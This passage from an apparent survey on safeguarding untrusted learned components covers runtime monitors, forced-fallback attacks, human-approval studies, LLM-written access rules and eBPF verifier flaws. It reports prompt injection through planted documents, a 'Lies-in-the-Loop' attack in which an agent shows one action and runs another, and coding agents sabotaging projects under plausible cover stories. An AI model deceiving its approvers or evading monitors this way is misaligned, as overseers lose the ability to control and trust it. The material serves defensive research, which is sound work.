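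The next table shows the share of healthy cases in which a false alarm got through, first under a standard distortion of the sensors and then under one the attacker had tailored to the defence.

| Defence | Standard distortion | Fitted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | Not needed |
| Network trained on distorted data | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Statistical detector of unusual readings | 0% | 50.4% |
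| Wear check | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The statistical detector worked perfectly until the attacker adapted to it, much like the learned defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. The wear check still worked because its threshold is set in engine cycles, which directly limits how far an attacker can distort a prediction without being noticed.

That limit applies to a single prediction, but a patient attacker can make many small changes. Each accepted prediction becomes part of the history that the monitor uses to judge the next one, so the reference drifts along with the attack. This attacker caused false alarms on 63.8% of healthy predictions. Fixing the reference at a human inspection every 25 cycles reduced the figure to 48.0%, but inspections every 50 cycles gave 65.5%, because the old reference no longer matched the engine. The attacker also hid 22.1% of approaching failures, the same share as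 with no monitor.

### The decision check in ConfGuard

ConfGuard has a second check for planted text. A fixed rule works out how urgent the case is from the predicted life and its margin of error, and the language model's maintenance order must match that urgency. In one example, the prediction was 70 cycles with a range of about 42 to 98, so the rule called for an inspection. A planted service bulletin led the model to order immediate maintenance while still reporting the 70 correctly. A check on the number alone would have passed the order, but the second check rejected it.

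Planted text that targeted urgency succeeded in 29% of cases when the model had only a defensive prompt, and never when the decision check was in place. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that the design guarantees the zero, because the rule now sets the urgency instead of the language model. The model still chooses parts, technicians and dates, and attacks on those choices succeeded 16% of the time with ConfGuard and 18% without it. A separate gatekeeper that tracks where each value came from stopped all of these attacks but sent 24% of those cases to a person.

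When the attacker distorted the sensors, adding the decision check raised harmful orders from 54% with the prompt alone to 88%. With both checks, the figure was 12%. Without the decision check, the language model had sometimes ordered a precautionary inspection despite the false prediction, but the check forced it to follow the rule. Adding a correct gatekeeper can therefore reduce security if it enforces a rule on data that the attacker controls.

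### Guardrails in an operating system

Operating systems face the same choice between a fast learned component and a dependable old one. Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, propose "Guardrails for the OS", a way for developers to state what a learned component must do and what should happen when it doesn't. The system turns each statement into a monitor that runs in the kernel. They list six kinds of property:

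| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs resemble the training data | The current workload is of a kind the model was trained on |
| Similar inputs give similar outputs | Noise in a network measurement doesn't cause a large change in sending speed |
| Outputs are legal | The model doesn't allocate more memory than exists |
| Decisions are good enough | A learned cache does better than evicting items at random |
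| The model is worth its cost | Running it takes less time than it saves |
| The whole system stays fair and responsive | No program that is ready to run waits more than 100 ms |

When a property fails, the monitor can record the details for developers, replace the model with the older method, start retraining, or lower the priority of some programs or stop them.

Saxena and colleagues tried this on LinnOS, a model that predicts whether a flash drive is about to respond slowly. When it predicts a slow response, the system sends the request to a copy of the data on another drive. The model's harmful mistake is a "false submit", which sends a request to a slow drive. The guardrail checked once a second and turned the model off if more than 5% of requests were false submits. It turned the model off partway through the test, and the average delay then fell below that of the same system without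 the guardrail. The paper shows this in one graph and doesn't measure how often the guardrail would turn off a model that was working well. The rule also never turns the model back on.

This monitor measures the share of bad decisions, so it can act only after some have done harm, unlike a monitor that brakes before a collision. The delay is acceptable for disk requests because the harm is a second or so of slow reads.

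### Reserved capacity for promised deadlines

Another way to limit the harm is to keep part of the system permanently outside the adviser's control. In *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners*, Tsai (2026) does this for computers that run language models for many customers. The operator has promised some customers that their requests will finish by a deadline, and a learned component decides which requests to admit. If it admits too many, the promised requests get stuck in the queue. Tsai's guard reserves a fixed number of places per second for the promised requests and always serves them first, whatever the learned component recommends. The guard is always active, so the system doesn't switch to a fallback.

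Tsai ran this on two graphics processors with a 35-billion-parameter language model, using learned components of varying accuracy. Without the guard, 86% to 94% of the promised requests missed their deadlines, compared with none of 2,880 over 40 runs with it. Even an accurate learned component failed to protect the promised requests without the guard. When Tsai kept the reservation but served requests in order of arrival, 71% were late, so both parts of the guard are necessary. The guard delayed other customers' requests, about 98% of which were late in one of the guarded tests.

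The guarantee rests on a limit on how long a promised request can take. Suppose the computer handles C requests at once, none takes longer than s, and the guard admits at most B promised requests per window. A promised request waits for at most one running request to finish, and then the promised requests run in groups of C, so the longest possible time is s × (1 + B/C), with B/C rounded up. Tsai measured s as about 660 ms, and C was 4. If B is 4, every promised request finishes within 1,320 ms. The main test used a B of 6, which raises the limit to 1,980 ms, longer than the 1,820 ms deadline. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the perfect result measured in that test.

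The calculation also assumes that the reserved load fits the computer's capacity, that unfinished requests don't pile up from one window to the next, and that the system has correctly identified each customer before the learned component gets involved. Tsai tested what happens when conditions like these fail:

- With promised requests at 119% of capacity, 69% were late.
- With a deadline of 350 ms, shorter than the time a request takes to run, up to 49% were late.
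- When some requests were very large, 62% of the admitted ones were late, because the guard counts requests and not their size. A version that measured size had no late requests, but it rejected 38% of the promised ones.
- When requests arrived in realistic bursts, the guard rejected a third of the promised requests because they exceeded the reservation. All the ones it admitted were on time.

Identifying customers correctly matters as much as getting the arithmetic right. In a separate test on a widely used traffic controller, Tsai swapped the priority labels of two groups of requests. Five promised requests that had been on time before the swap were all late after it, because the controller relied on the labels.

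In one comparison, a fixed limit on each class of customer did about as well as the guard and was much simpler. Both kept every promised request on time, while a single limit for everyone left 75% late. The per-class limit protected the promised requests by reserving a share for them that nobody else could use.

### The cost of caution

| Design | Failures without it | Failures with it | Measured cost of caution |
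|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | Collision in 10 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 | Needless stop in 9 of 10 runs past a harmless obstacle |
| Synergistic Simplex | Collision in 10 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 | Needless stop in 3 of 10 |
| ConfGuard's wear check | False alarm possible on 52.9% of healthy predictions (with a fixed range) | 4.6% | A person reviews 2.7% of unattacked predictions |
| Reserved capacity | 86–94% of promised requests late | 0% | In bursts, a third of promised requests rejected |

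The researchers caused a fault or attack in every test behind the failure columns, so those columns don't show how many accidents a monitor would prevent in a year. The needless stops have a similar limitation because the network had missed the harmless obstacle in those runs too, and the monitor wouldn't normally intervene over an obstacle the network had detected.

The designs in the table that interfere less with normal operation need more information, and that information has to be trusted. Synergistic Simplex stops less often because it relies on the lane detector, and Jäger and colleagues' robot can stray further because its monitor relies on an estimate of the path. ConfGuard interferes little for a better reason, which is that wear follows a simple law. Its monitor can therefore be strict about impossible predictions without rejecting many real ones, but few systems follow such a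 law.

### Forcing the fallback

An attacker may want the fallback to take over. Arunkumar and colleagues tested this by choosing sensor distortions to trip ConfGuard's monitor as often as possible. The monitor sent 96.1% of cases to a person. No harmful order went out, but the system did almost no work. They point out that the attack is easy to notice because referrals rise far above the normal rate. They have no tested defence against it, but suggest limiting referrals per machine.

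The other designs have different weaknesses. If someone left an object in the next lane that lidar detects but the neural network misses, a car with Perception Simplex would probably stop beside it. Once the rover in the corridor stops, it stays there until a person releases it, so a thrown box is enough to hold it in place. Saxena and colleagues warn that a malicious program could repeatedly trigger retraining to waste resources. They also warn that two guardrails may trigger each other, so that the system keeps switching between them even without an attacker. Tsai's guard has no switch to trip, but anyone who can send requests in a customer's name can use up the places reserved for that customer.

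An attacker who can trip the monitor at will can reduce the system to the performance of its fallback. The loss is small for LinnOS because its fallback is the ordinary disk software people used before, which can run indefinitely. If the fallback stops a car in a traffic lane, however, the car can't stay there safely, and the proof about stationary obstacles ahead doesn't cover vehicles approaching from behind.

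A fallback that relies on human reviewers can run out of capacity. Arunkumar and colleagues allow half an hour for each referral. In their tests with the language model, ConfGuard referred 8% of cases without an attack, so 100 decisions a day would take four hours of staff time. Under the forced-fallback attack, they would take 48 hours. Staff would have to leave cases waiting, approve them without proper review, or turn off the monitor, which would let the original attacks through again.

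## Experiments with people as the checker

Some systems send every recommendation to a person, not only the ones that a monitor rejects, and act only after that person clicks "approve". As in the hospital, the trusted part then includes the approver and whatever decides what the approver sees.

### What the approver depends on

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A planted note from a supplier leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user allows this tool and this recipient, and everything on the screen is true, but the screen doesn't show that the file contains the rows the user wanted to keep private.

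The screen can also be false, because coding agents often write the summary that the user approves. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) discusses an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, in which a compromised agent shows a harmless description while a different action runs. The trusted part therefore also includes the software that draws the screen and the link between the approved action and the one that runs.

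### People who receive wrong advice

Accurate information on the screen helps only if the approver weighs it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it. Researchers measure it by mixing some wrong advice in with correct advice.

The trial closest to security work is Bono (2025), *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Bono, of Microsoft, tested the company's agent for sorting emails that employees have reported as suspicious. In the trial, 167 professional security analysts each judged 25 emails. By random assignment, 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, 52 saw nothing from the agent, and the rest saw only its ordering of the emails. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in each set. One malicious email was labeled harmless, with a plausible reason, and one harmless email was labeled malicious.

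In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 eardrum images to 259 Swedish doctors and medical students. The participants diagnosed all the images unaided, then again with advice from a fictitious AI system that was wrong about three of them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors.

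In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers whether assertions written by a language model correctly described what a function does. Assertions are short automatic checks.

| Study | Measure | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | Malicious emails caught | 82–83% | 88% | 54% |
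| Hedman and colleagues, 18 images | Correct diagnoses | 67% | 83% | – |
| Hedman and colleagues, 3 harder images | Correct diagnoses | 41% | – | 25% |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* | Score for diagnostic reasoning | Not tested | 84.9% | 73.3% (errors in half the cases) |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Correct judgements of assertions | Not tested | 74% | 49% |

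Bono's analysts missed 17% of the planted malicious emails without advice and 46% when the agent called them harmless. False "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect, as analysts marked 54% of those harmless emails as malicious, against 48% without advice. Bono had told the analysts that the agent's "harmless" verdicts were 95% reliable and its "malicious" ones 80%, which may explain the difference. An attacker usually wants the agent to call a malicious email harmless, and analysts questioned "harmless" verdicts less.

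The 73.3% figure for the trained doctors understates the harm, because the advice they were given was sound in three of the six cases. After adjustment, the errors lowered their score by 14 points over all six. If scores on the three sound cases were unaffected, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. The loss would be larger for doctors who read the advice, since only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The programmers did no better than chance on incorrect assertions, yet they were as confident about these as about the correct ones.

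In the eardrum study, right advice raised accuracy by 16 points and wrong advice lowered it by 16. On those figures, an adviser improves average accuracy as long as it is right more than half the time. But an attacker can build up trust first and save the wrong advice for the case that matters. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read ten mammograms with correct suggestions, then 40 more, 12 of which came with wrong suggestions. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

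### Explanations and sources

Designers often add an explanation so that people can check the advice, but an explanation can also persuade them to accept a wrong answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each, then showed them a language model's answers with sources and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor had been right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These samples are small, and the doctors themselves judged whether the sources supported the model, so those who were already wavering may have judged more generously.

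Kaufman and colleagues found that plain-language comments on the assertions did not improve programmers' judgement overall. Poor comments made programmers less accurate than good comments did, and more confident than they were with no comment.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result from a randomised experiment with 101 radiologists. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without advice, while a bare diagnosis added only 5.0 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the three formats, a ranked list of five diagnoses did worst. When the top diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed it 80% of the time, against about 30% with the other two formats. Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning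 came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often in that format. The advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. The experiment also tested only GPT-4's own errors, not advice written to deceive.

### Approval prompts

The participants in these experiments judged a few dozen cases at most, but a programmer who uses a coding agent may get hundreds of approval prompts in a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of them. Most requests are harmless, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the real command in one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17%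 early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with a classifier. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The exact rates may therefore not carry over to ordinary work, but a miss rate above 80% could be much lower there and still be high.

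Users seem to review larger decisions more carefully. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, although a rejected plan may be unwanted rather than dangerous.

Many approval prompts give even a careful reader too little information to judge the request. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Before testing a new kind of prompt, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users about their habits. Three read prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts from appearing.

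People are poor checkers when the agent is deceiving them. In *Coding With "Enemy"*, more than 100 developers each spent about five hours on a project with a coding agent that tried to slip in malicious code. The experiment used four recent models, and 94% of the developers failed to detect the sabotage. Their feedback suggested that they reviewed little of the code, trusted the agent too much and found its cover story plausible. When a safety monitor raised warnings, 56% still accepted the malicious code. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) put 303 people through scenarios with a compromised agent and concluded that warnings should interrupt the user's work and be quick to verify.

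### Showing the effect of an action

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better screen helps. They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests like the one about the invoices.

| What the screen shows | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
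| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

For the invoices, the last screen shows that the attachment was built from raw rows and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the effect could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from about 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. Stating the effect didn't help when the harm depended on several steps in sequence, where people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the two fuller screens.

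The statement of the effect comes from a program that records what the agent did and does not use the agent's account, so that program is now in the trusted part. In a separate test it detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and the reviewer gets no correct statement about the ones it misses. When Hossain and colleagues let the program block actions without asking anyone, the rate of harmful effects with one agent fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. If software can work out the effect and there is a rule against it, blocking the action is probably safer than asking a person.

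### The number of prompts

The expected number of harmful actions that get through is the number of requests, times the share that are harmful, times the share of those that the reviewer misses. The table assumes that one request in 1,000 is harmful. It uses the lowest miss rate in Hossain and colleagues' study and the 95% miss rate that Anthropic measured after 50 prompts. The two experiments used different harmful requests, so the table is only an illustration.

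| Requests per day | Harmful requests missed | Harmful actions approved | Time needed at 33 s per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | One every 208 days | 11 minutes |
| 2,000 | 24% | One every 2 days | 18 hours |
| 2,000 | 95% | Nearly 2 per day | The reviewer no longer takes 33 s |

The second row would need three full-time reviewers. With only one reviewer, the third row is more likely, and 100 times as many requests would lead to about 400 times as many harmful approvals.

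An attacker who can try again succeeds more often than these averages suggest. If the reviewer misses 24% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries five times has a 75% chance of getting at least one request through. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) considers rate limits and a lockout after several refusals. Both reduce the number of attempts, but a human reviewer can still miss any that remain.

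People don't necessarily check prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Actions beyond the task that were blocked |
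|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approves some and refers the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action individually. Some of these actions may have been welcome, since nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, which was probably too short to cause the fatigue that fewer prompts should prevent.

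To address fatigue, Anthropic lets a classifier decide most requests. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with the testers. Because the classifier is a learned guard, it becomes part of the trusted computing base. After Anthropic strengthened it, it still missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research built to defeat it.

Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have helped very little. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. They would have refused about 16 if their failures had been independent of the classifier's. Littlewood and Rushby's warning about two ordinary channels applies here too, because the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

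### Deciding first, and signals of doubt

A common suggestion is that people should make their own decision before they see the advice. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the doctors did this, but they still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a source seemed to support the model's wrong one. No group saw the advice first, so the study can't show whether the order helped. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested the AI as both a first and a second opinion. Doctors using the AI in either role did better than those using conventional resources, but did not reliably beat the AI alone. *ContextBuddy* (2025), on security analysts, notes that delaying advice can lead experienced people to distrust it even when it is good.

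There is better evidence for showing the checker a signal of doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with ChatGPT's advice, which contained planted errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Because the traffic light showed the average rating from three other language models, it can fail in the same way as the adviser. A false green light might make doctors less careful than no light at all.

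### When a human check helps

People can catch errors that no written rule covers. Bono's analysts caught 54% of the malicious emails that the agent had classified as harmless, even though they saw its wrong verdict. Microsoft's product closes emails classified as harmless without human review. Bono recommends this because analysts mostly agree with the agent about these emails and their time is scarce. This is sensible when the agent's mistakes are rare accidents, but riskier when attackers write emails to cause them, because nobody reviews the emails that succeed.

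An adviser can also help people a lot when nobody is attacking it. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, found that 162 administrators of access policies were 48% more accurate with an agent's help. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with pathologists in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists adopted the wrong advice, with harmful results, in 12 of those cases, or about one in ten.

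A person who makes the final decision with an adviser's help often does better than they would alone but worse than the adviser. The counts in Chanda and colleagues' study imply that the model alone was right 87.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the doctors it advised. In the eardrum study, the figures were 86% and 75%.

An agent and an analyst together can make fewer errors of one kind than either would alone if an action requires both to agree. Bono calculated the results for an agent that is 80% accurate on both measures below, counting an email as malicious only if the agent and the analyst both say so.

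| Who decides | "Malicious" verdicts that are right | Malicious emails caught |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 42% | 79% |
| Agent alone | 80% | 80% |
| Both must say "malicious" | 88% | 70% |

Requiring agreement reduced false alarms but let more malicious emails through. The hospital can benefit from the same rule by requiring both the adviser and a person to approve access to records, so that either can refuse. This makes wrongful grants rarer but leads to more refusals for people like the cardiologist.

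The second approval adds little if the reviewer only reads the adviser's summary of "called to see patient, chest pain", because whatever misled the adviser will probably mislead the reviewer. A reviewer who phones the ward gets an answer that the attacker doesn't control. The hospital gets a few emergency requests a night, so reviewers have time to call.

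## Audits of the trusted part

A gatekeeper that handles thousands of requests can't confirm each one with the ward, so it has to work from written rules. The hospital then has to trust those rules, the code that applies them and the software underneath. Researchers who examined such parts found errors in all three.

### Prohibitions written from a policy's text

The proof about the hard-deny set, the list of requests that a gatekeeper must always refuse, holds whatever is on the list. It doesn't show that the list is right. In October 2026 Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati audited such lists for all five policies in ABAC Lab, a public collection of access-control policies. Each policy has a description in ordinary English and a set of formal rules that determine exactly which requests to grant. The audit had three steps:

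1. A writer read only the English description and turned each sentence that sounded like a prohibition into a clause.
2. The researchers recorded the clauses before checking them.
3. A program compared each clause with every possible request, up to 794,250 for one policy. A clause failed if it would refuse even one request that the formal rules grant.

One of the researchers, who also knew the results of the checks, wrote the first lists. Three language models therefore repeated the exercise, seeing the descriptions and attribute names but not the formal rules. The main count covers only clauses based on a sentence that states a restriction with "only", "except" or "unless". The researcher's clauses failed in 16 of 23 cases and the models' in 63 of 109.

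| Writer | Clauses that failed | Legitimate requests refused, E-Document | Legitimate requests refused, Workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 16 of 23 | 51.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 36 | 15.9% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 38 | 26.5% | 59.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23 of 35 | 70.2% | 78.0% |

The last two columns show what would happen if an operator used each writer's whole list without checking it. They cover the only two policies whose descriptions contain explicit restrictions. In both policies, several organisations share one system, and each has its own section of the text.

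Most failures happened because "only" applied to one part of the policy text, but the clause based on it applied everywhere. For example, one sentence in the E-Document policy reserves sending, viewing and searching invoices for a bank's sales department, while another rule lets the same bank's auditors read invoices. A clause based on the first sentence wrongly refuses the auditors. All four writers made this mistake. Across the failed clauses, 97% of the wrongly refused requests were granted by another rule. Limiting each clause to the organisation named in the section heading repaired just 11 of 79, because "only" usually applied to a smaller part of the text that no attribute in the data identifies.

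Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal which clauses are wrong. In the Workforce policy, one company limits stock-refill notices to its provisioning group, and another limits them to technician support. The author turned both sentences into clauses that applied to every company. Although the sentences have the same form, the provisioning clause refused 20 legitimate requests and the technician-support clause refused none.

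Random testing can miss such errors too. A clause that refuses 400 legitimate requests out of 600,000 has about an even chance of passing a test on 1,000 random requests. The complete check of all the clauses took about a tenth of a second on a 2014 laptop. For policies with too many possible requests to list, a solver can search for a request that the clause refuses but the rules grant.

An operator who measures only wrongful grants might even prefer a faulty list. On E-Document, the rate of wrongful grants was 8% with the author's unchecked list and 28% with the checked one. The unchecked list achieved the lower rate by refusing so much that the system withheld 54% of legitimate access.

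The check also depends on the formal rules being complete and correct. If the bank never meant its auditors to read invoices, the check would reject a correct clause and leave the mistaken permission in place. The hospital has no formal rule for which emergency requests are legitimate. It could compare its clauses with past requests that reviewers approved, but these are only a sample. The audit also didn't cover missing prohibitions, which are more dangerous than excessive ones because they leave the decision to the adviser. No practising administrator took part, so the failure rate for people who write such rules for a living is unknown.

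### Rules that cover nothing

A clause that matches no request passes the check automatically, since it can't refuse anything legitimate. Twelve of the models' 113 clauses matched no request. For example, one sentence in E-Document restricts what "registered private receivers" may do, but all 16 private receivers in the data are unregistered. All three models wrote a clause for that sentence, and none of those clauses had any effect.

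That clause might begin to work once somebody registers, but a clause with the wrong name in it never will. The Workforce description refers to creating a work order, but the software has only the actions "createOneTimeWorkOrder" and "createRecurrentWorkOrder", so a ban on "create" matches nothing. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati deliberately wrote six clauses with the informal names from the text, and all six passed even though they covered nothing.

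To fix this, the same program can count how many requests each clause covers, with no extra work. An operator who sees a count of zero can then find out whether the population is empty or the name is wrong.

### Rules that language models write for agents

Language models already turn written policies into enforceable rules, and designs such as Progent use the models to write an agent's permissions for each task. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati know of no earlier study that checked a generated list of prohibitions against every request. Earlier work tested generated policies or compared them with reference policies.

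Their failure rates, from 50% to 66% depending on the model, may not carry over to agents. An agent's rules usually list what one task needs, so the model doesn't have to reconcile sentences from distant parts of a long document. Users notice when a rule that is too strict makes the agent fail at its task, but a rule that is too loose causes no trouble until somebody attacks. Progent's results on AgentDojo measure the harm from loose rules under particular attacks, not the share of rules that were wrong.

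Moon and Varshney had language models write specifications for an agent framework. A model that writes a specification by looking at what the software does may simply restate that behavior, and the software would then pass whatever it did. To prevent this, their process limits the information available to the step that writes the safety properties. A specification written this way can still leave out an effect, as in the case of the agent with the empty field.

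### Rules learned from past decisions

Organisations can also extract rules from logs. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati examined a design in which these rules decide the requests they cover and the adviser decides the rest. An obvious way to build this design is to generate many candidate rules, rank them and keep the best few hundred.

They tried this on four policies, keeping 100, 300 or 1,000 rules each time. They ranked the rules in the two most common ways, by the number of records a rule matches and by its accuracy, with ties going to the rule that matches more records. All 24 resulting rule sets contained only denials, because these policies grant between 2% and 5.5% of possible requests, so rules that deny match far more records. A rule set like this never grants a request wrongly, so it looks perfect to anyone who measures only wrongful grants. Choosing the best denials and the best permissions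 separately solved the problem in all 12 cases.

Errors in the log cause another failure. Suppose reviewers made the wrong decision in 15% of the logged cases, at random. A perfectly correct rule then agrees with about 85% of the records it matches. If the operator keeps only rules that agree with at least 90%, a correct rule survives by luck:

- 19% of the time if it matches 36 records;
- 2.5% of the time if it matches 200;
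- about twice in a million if it matches 1,000.

Collecting more data therefore makes the operator less likely to keep the correct rule. Setting the threshold below 85% avoids this. The calculation assumes independent errors. When the researchers concentrated errors in particular groups of users, up to 73% of correct rules passed the 90% threshold.

### The Linux kernel's verifier

Even correct rules need code to enforce them. One of the most heavily examined checkers is the eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel. eBPF lets people load small programs into the kernel to filter network traffic, record what software does or enforce security rules. These programs come from an untrusted source and run with access to the kernel's memory, so the verifier acts as a gatekeeper and must check each one first.

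The verifier follows the possible paths through a program and tracks the range of values each variable can have. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that this method rejects. The program has 800 bytes of space. It first writes n bytes, where n is between 0 and 800, and then writes up to 800 − n bytes in the space that remains. The verifier records that the second write starts somewhere between 0 and 800 and has a length between 0 and 800, but not that the start and length add up to at most 800. It therefore calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600.

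Developers have added code to handle such cases and to support new features, and this has brought more flaws. Huang, Sampson and colleagues (2025) report in *SoK: Challenges and Paths Toward Memory Safety for eBPF* that the verifier has more than 22,000 lines in a recent version of Linux, 11 times its original size. They count 46 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in it from 2024. Syzbot, an automatic testing service, had reported 325 memory errors in the eBPF subsystem since 2016, 169 of them since 2023. Programs that the verifier had accepted triggered all of these errors.

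Huang and colleagues trace the 2024 flaws to three weaknesses: incorrect checks, missing checks, and parts of the system that the verifier doesn't examine. A vulnerability from 2023 is an example of the first. To save time, the verifier skips a path if it resembles one it has already approved. In this case, it failed to record that one value depended on another, so it skipped unsafe paths. An attacker's program could reserve 64 bytes and then use an address 128 bytes from the start of the block.

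Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *eBPF Security in the Wild*, combined kernel fixes, Syzbot reports and public vulnerability records, and found that most failures occurred while accepted programs were running. Fewer occurred in the verifier or in the compiler that translates programs into machine code. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, hold that the verifier has the most catalogued vulnerabilities. The two surveys probably differ partly because they classify failures differently. If an accepted program misuses a kernel function and corrupts memory, Huang and colleagues count this as a failure of the verifier to reject the program, whereas Chen and colleagues classify it by where the failure happened. Chen and colleagues also include timing and concurrency errors, which Huang and colleagues leave out. Under either classification, an operator who trusts eBPF has to trust much more than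 the verifier.

Programs can also do harm without breaking any rule the verifier enforces. *Heimdall* (2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to translate eBPF programs into Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. With Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found nine bugs in real programs that the verifier had accepted, and developers have fixed eight. The worst bug copied a fixed number of bytes from a shorter piece of text, which passed about 4 KB of neighbouring kernel memory to ordinary software each time. The verifier can check that the destination has enough room, but it can't determine where the text ends. The leaked memory included addresses that would help an attacker defeat another kernel defence.

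### Trusting less of the verifier

One response is to limit who may submit programs. According to Voss (2026), most Linux distributions have blocked eBPF for ordinary users by default since kernel version 5.13. This makes flaws in the verifier harder to reach, but the system relies on the verifier just as much to check programs from software that still has permission.

Sun and Su (2025), in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, reduce what the verifier has to get right. They divide its work into a complicated part, which estimates the range of each value, and a simpler part, which decides whether a program is safe if those ranges are correct. Their system then adds instructions that test the ranges while the program runs, so an error in the complicated part doesn't put memory at risk. If the verifier estimates that an offset is between 0 and 63 and the real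 value is 128, the kernel stops the program before it can use the resulting address.

This made the trusted code 4.5 times smaller, slowed programs by 1.2% on average and made them 4.8% larger. Sun and Su also ran known exploits against the verifier's estimates, and the modified kernel caught the forbidden memory accesses. The design works much like a monitor behind a gatekeeper. Its security depends on the simpler checks and the code that inserts the tests, and it covers only accesses outside the permitted memory. Their prototype needs a processor feature that many machines lack, which protects addresses from tampering.

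Another response is to have the untrusted side supply a proof. In the BCF system, when the verifier can't establish that a program is safe, it sends the open question to a solver outside the kernel. The solver returns a certificate, and a checker in the kernel goes through it step by step. For the program with 800 bytes of space, the certificate has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Its central step is that n + (800 − n) = 800.

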